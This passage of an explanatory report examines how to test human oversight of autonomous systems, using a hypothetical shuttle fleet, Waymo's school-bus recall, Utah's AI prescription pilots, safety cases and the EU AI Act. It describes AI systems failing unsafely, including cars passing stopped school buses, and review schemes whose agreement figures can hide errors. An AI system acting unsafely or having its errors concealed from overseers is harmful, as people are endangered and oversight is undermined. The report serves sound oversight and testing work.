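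The averages for each step are unchanged, and the overall result has risen from 77 to 81 percent. But oversight now catches only about a quarter of the hard failures, which are the main reason for having operators. A company should therefore report results by type of failure as well as overall.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the share of failures caught, because operators who rush to meet a deadline make more mistakes. If the 90 percent for correct decisions came from a test without a time limit, and only 70 percent of the answers given in time are correct, the share caught falls to 60 percent. The calculation should use the share of correct decisions among answers that arrived in time, for failures that the monitor detected. That figure is hard to get without testing the steps together.

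### A test plan

The company first needs a set of failures for which it knows the correct response. It can take some from its own logs, stage others on a closed course, and use a simulator to search for combinations nobody listed. It should withhold part of the set from the engineers who tune the monitor, because otherwise the test would only show that they fixed the cases they had seen.

The staged requests suggested earlier for keeping operators alert can also serve as a test, but they enter the chain after the monitor, so they measure only response and decision. To test detection as well, the company has to put a hose in front of a real or simulated shuttle and let the software run. Operators should not know which shift contains the test, and hazards should be about as rare as in service, because people miss rare hazards more often.

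A failure counts as caught only if the shuttle avoids the unsafe action. An alarm that comes too late does not count, nor does a correct answer that reaches the shuttle after it has driven over the hose.

The test also has to include false alarms, because operators can make a safe situation dangerous. The fleet has 72 false alarms an hour. Suppose operators turn a safe plan into an unsafe one in just 2 percent of them:

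| Arrangement | Failures not prevented | Unsafe actions introduced | Total per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuttles alone | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Shuttles with operators | 0.46 | 1.44 | 1.90 |

Oversight that catches 77 percent of failures can reduce unsafe actions by only 5 percent. A test containing only real failures would not have shown this.

The company should test simultaneous requests separately. If ten requests arrive at once and each takes a minute, the three operators can answer only three within the first minute. With a one-minute deadline, the share of failures caught then drops from 77 percent to about 26 percent. If 50 requests arrive at once, the share drops to about 5 percent, and the last shuttle waits about 17 minutes. The company should find the number of requests at which its service stops being safe, and include a lost connection and a busy emergency line in the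 same exercise.

Finally, the company should test the human alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. For the shuttles, "human alone" would mean an attentive driver on board, and for a hospital it would mean clinicians without the model. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it well enough that the pair outperforms either alone. The company can establish the third only by comparing the pair with both the human and the machine.

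A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks. Pairs tended to do better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of the participants were trained operators, so the average may not apply to a control room. Still, a company can't assume that adding a person helps.

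With 100 inserted failures, a result of 77 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 1,000, the margin is under 3 points. At two inserted failures per operator per hour, the control room would complete 1,000 in a week. The true margin would be wider if only a few operators took part, because each person's habits would affect many answers.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and originally drafted under Koopman's lead, requires one. The developer has to state its own claims, justify them and have someone independent assess them, but the standard doesn't set a pass mark for road tests.

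For the shuttles, the top claim about oversight might be that it prevents at least 75 percent of the unsafe actions the software would otherwise take, on dry city streets, with no more than three requests at once. The case then divides this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor detects 95% of failures | 1,000 failures staged on a closed course | A kind of failure that it never detects |
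| Operators answer 90% of requests in time | Waiting times from service and from drills | A day with a long queue |
| 90% of timely answers are correct | Staged requests during ordinary shifts | A new screen, or much more haste |
| The three steps together catch 75% | Tests of the whole chain | A lower result for any important type of failure |

The last row is easy to leave out because the other three seem to imply it. The right-hand column contains what UL 4600 calls *safety performance indicators*, measurements with a threshold attached to a claim. For example, if the share of staged hazards caught over a month drops below 75 percent, the claim is no longer true, and the company has to restrict the service or find out why.

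Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS in 2021 as a method for building the part of the safety argument that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: define what the component contributes to the system's safety, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model, and show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the system. In the third stage, a reviewer of the camera model should notice that the data contain hardly any hoses on wet streets. AMLAS covers only the component, so the wider safety case has to cover the operators.

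The people who write a safety case usually want to use the system, which is a serious weakness. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case for oversight needs a reviewer with the authority to plant failures and see what happens, as well as to read the document.

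### What the law requires

Regulators have started to require both human oversight and evidence for it, though several of the rules do not apply yet.

| Rules | Requirements relevant to oversight | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
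| UN Regulation 157 | A Level 3 car must warn the driver and keep driving during the handover | In force |
| UN draft regulation on automated driving systems | A safety case, an audit of how the maker manages safety, and reports from service | Sent for a vote in June 2026; cannot take effect before about January 2027 |
| EASA's proposed specifications for AI | Assurance of learned components and of how people work with them | Proposed in November 2025; not yet binding |
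| California's rules for autonomous vehicles | Fast answers to emergency officials, and remote assistants who can stop a vehicle | In force |

Article 14 is the broadest and requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard it and interrupt the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

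The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as managing a power grid, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing new rules for them.

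EASA's proposal, part of that work in aviation, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the first to particular parts of aviation. The UN draft would extend international rules well beyond the lane-keeping systems of Regulation 157.

California's rules are the most concrete, because an inspector can measure how quickly a company answers a call. But a company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still employ assistants who misidentify school buses. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum share of failures that oversight must catch.

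### Oversight in name only

A company can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by putting somebody in front of a screen. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include humans "to check a box" but are not designed to support or respect their judgement. They cite an earlier warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell". This could easily happen in the shuttle fleet, where an operator who pressed "proceed" every time would be right on 97 percent of alarms but would never catch a problem.

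Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that current laws require a human to be present but do little to ensure that the human can oversee the system. The operator can then become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a design that made the job impossible. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the operator, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

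Htin would use negligence law to correct this. A well-known American test treats a party as negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

When the shuttle was evenly unsure about the school bus, the second opinion reduced the chance that the signals were active from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. With a loss of 10,000, that reduction is worth about 196. A request costs 50, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. The calculation needs a measured error rate for operators, which is another reason to test them.

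The article proposes requiring companies to design the operator's role around human abilities, prove that the model is robust, and report failures after release. The duty to train operators for failures as well as normal operation seems particularly useful. Htin also suggests that courts presume negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer followed a recognised standard. This would help victims, but it could recreate the original problem, since a developer can complete every document a standard requires and still have oversight that catches nothing.

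*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) starts from a concept that arose in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human control is meaningful if the system responds to human reasons, and if at least one person can exert control and is morally responsible for what the system does. Calvert describes a scoring method from research on automated driving that estimates how much control each person involved can exert.

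Such a score can expose a bad design before anyone runs a test. A remote operator who had to watch 67 shuttles at once should score close to zero. But a high score shows only that a person could intervene. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, which is the better standard. Inserting failures is the most direct way to measure that reduction without waiting for accidents. A regulator could require separate results for each type of failure and insert some of the failures itself.

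### Retesting after an update

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, this method interacted badly with an existing feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

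A test of the prediction software alone might have shown an improvement. The fault appeared only when an older, unchanged rule used the new predictions. The cars were then driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), so even a rare fault was bound to recur.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company validated a correction and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall report lists 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fixes sufficient.

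Incidents continued after Waymo told Austin's school district about the updates, and the district had counted five by the time of the recall, according to The Robot Report. The case in which a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" followed in January, and the NTSB is also examining an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

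The fix may still have made a difference. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 60 in the 50 weeks after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.2. A proper comparison needs the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period. But Waymo claimed that the update had addressed the problem, and a long series of later incidents is evidence against that claim even if the rate fell.

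Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and many violations, including the first event in Waymo's recall report, don't lead to a citation.

The recall report does not give the number of encounters in Waymo's validation. Replaying the 12 cited cases would not have been enough, because 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent, and the engineers had probably used those cases to design the correction. The validation would have needed new encounters on different streets, in different light and with other cars passing the bus. It would also have needed to include remote assistants, since a car that correctly stops and requests help can still receive a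 wrong answer.

Restricting the service until such tests are complete is the safest course. Waymo has done this for other faults. NHTSA reports that when Waymo's cars were at risk of driving into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's recall notice. For school buses, Waymo could have done the same by accepting the Austin school district's request to avoid schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have inconvenienced some passengers for a few hours a day.

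A company can decide before an update which tests it will repeat. Htin points to a model for this in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes, the method for validating each one and the risks. For the shuttles, it might begin like this:

| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New camera model | The monitor's threshold, the rule for handing over, and the whole chain |
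| New operator screen | Operators' speed and decisions, on real hazards and false alarms |
| Larger fleet | Waiting times and simultaneous requests |
| New city | The competence boundary, and operators' knowledge of local rules |

The first row includes the operators even though their work has not changed. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in 2019 that switching to a more accurate model can make the human and model perform worse together, because people have learned when to distrust the old model and the new one fails in different cases. Suppose the old and new camera models face the same 1,000 staged hazards, and the new one corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes but makes 10 new ones. The new model makes 30 fewer mistakes overall, but the operators have never seen it fail in those 10 cases and may trust it there.

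### Loosening oversight in stages

A developer with good results will want to reduce human review. In October 2026, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

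- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate could still be about 3 percent, or up to 15 wrong prescriptions among the next 500 patients. If those patients' prescriptions also had no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for all 600 would be 0.5 percent.

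Even the 3 percent bound holds only if physicians notice every error. They see the AI's choice before they approve it, so automation bias may make them too lenient. If they notice only 60 percent of errors, 100 clean reviews support an upper bound of 5 percent instead of 3. Utah could measure how many errors they notice by planting a few wrong prescriptions among those awaiting approval, or by asking physicians in some cases to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's.

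The plan is more reasonable than it looks from these figures because the stakes are low. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Patients can usually stop using a wrong cream easily. In the shuttle example, the threshold for handing over was an error rate of 2.5 percent, so 100 decisions without an error would not be enough even to leave the first stage.

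Utah has more experience with an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10 percent. If the first 250 contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2 percent. Counting each class separately makes sense because error-free renewals of blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about antidepressants.

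A state official told Axios that the company's data from before the pilot showed its AI matched doctors in more than 99 percent of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in the first months of operation, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's decisions to renew, and with 97 percent after a second physician's review. The company may have counted agreement differently before the launch, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a developer's tests from before launch.

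The rise in agreement from 91 to 97 percent is also less reassuring than it looks. The Utah Department of Commerce says in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that disagreements go to further review. If only those cases are reviewed again, the agreement rate can rise but never fall, and any error shared by the AI and the first physician stays hidden. Reviewing some agreed cases again would correct this.

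The AI referred 28 percent of requests to physicians, who considered 69 percent of those referrals appropriate. That is a far smaller share of false alarms than the shuttle monitor's 38 for each real one, so these physicians have much less reason to ignore the referrals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample is small and that the company's own physicians did the review. The state has begun an independent review.

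In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The department refused, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a fair defence of the first stage, but it doesn't address what happens when that review ends. The first stage's results come from the physician and the AI together, but in the last stage the AI mostly works alone, so the state needs to know how often physicians prevented an error and how serious those errors were.

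The department's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), to which its licensing division is also a party, requires much of this information. Doctronic must report each month how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its refusals, along with complaints and any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time.

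Sampling is slow to detect a new problem. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong prescriptions to 2 percent, the service issues 500 a week, and a physician checks 50 of them. The chance that the week's sample contains at least one wrong prescription is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

By the end of that week, about ten patients have received a wrong prescription, and there is still a one-in-three chance that nobody has noticed. After an update, the service should therefore return to an earlier stage until it has passed its tests again. The same rule would suit the shuttles. The company could let them pass parked delivery vans without approval once the evidence supported it, and require approval again after each new camera model or the first unsafe pass.
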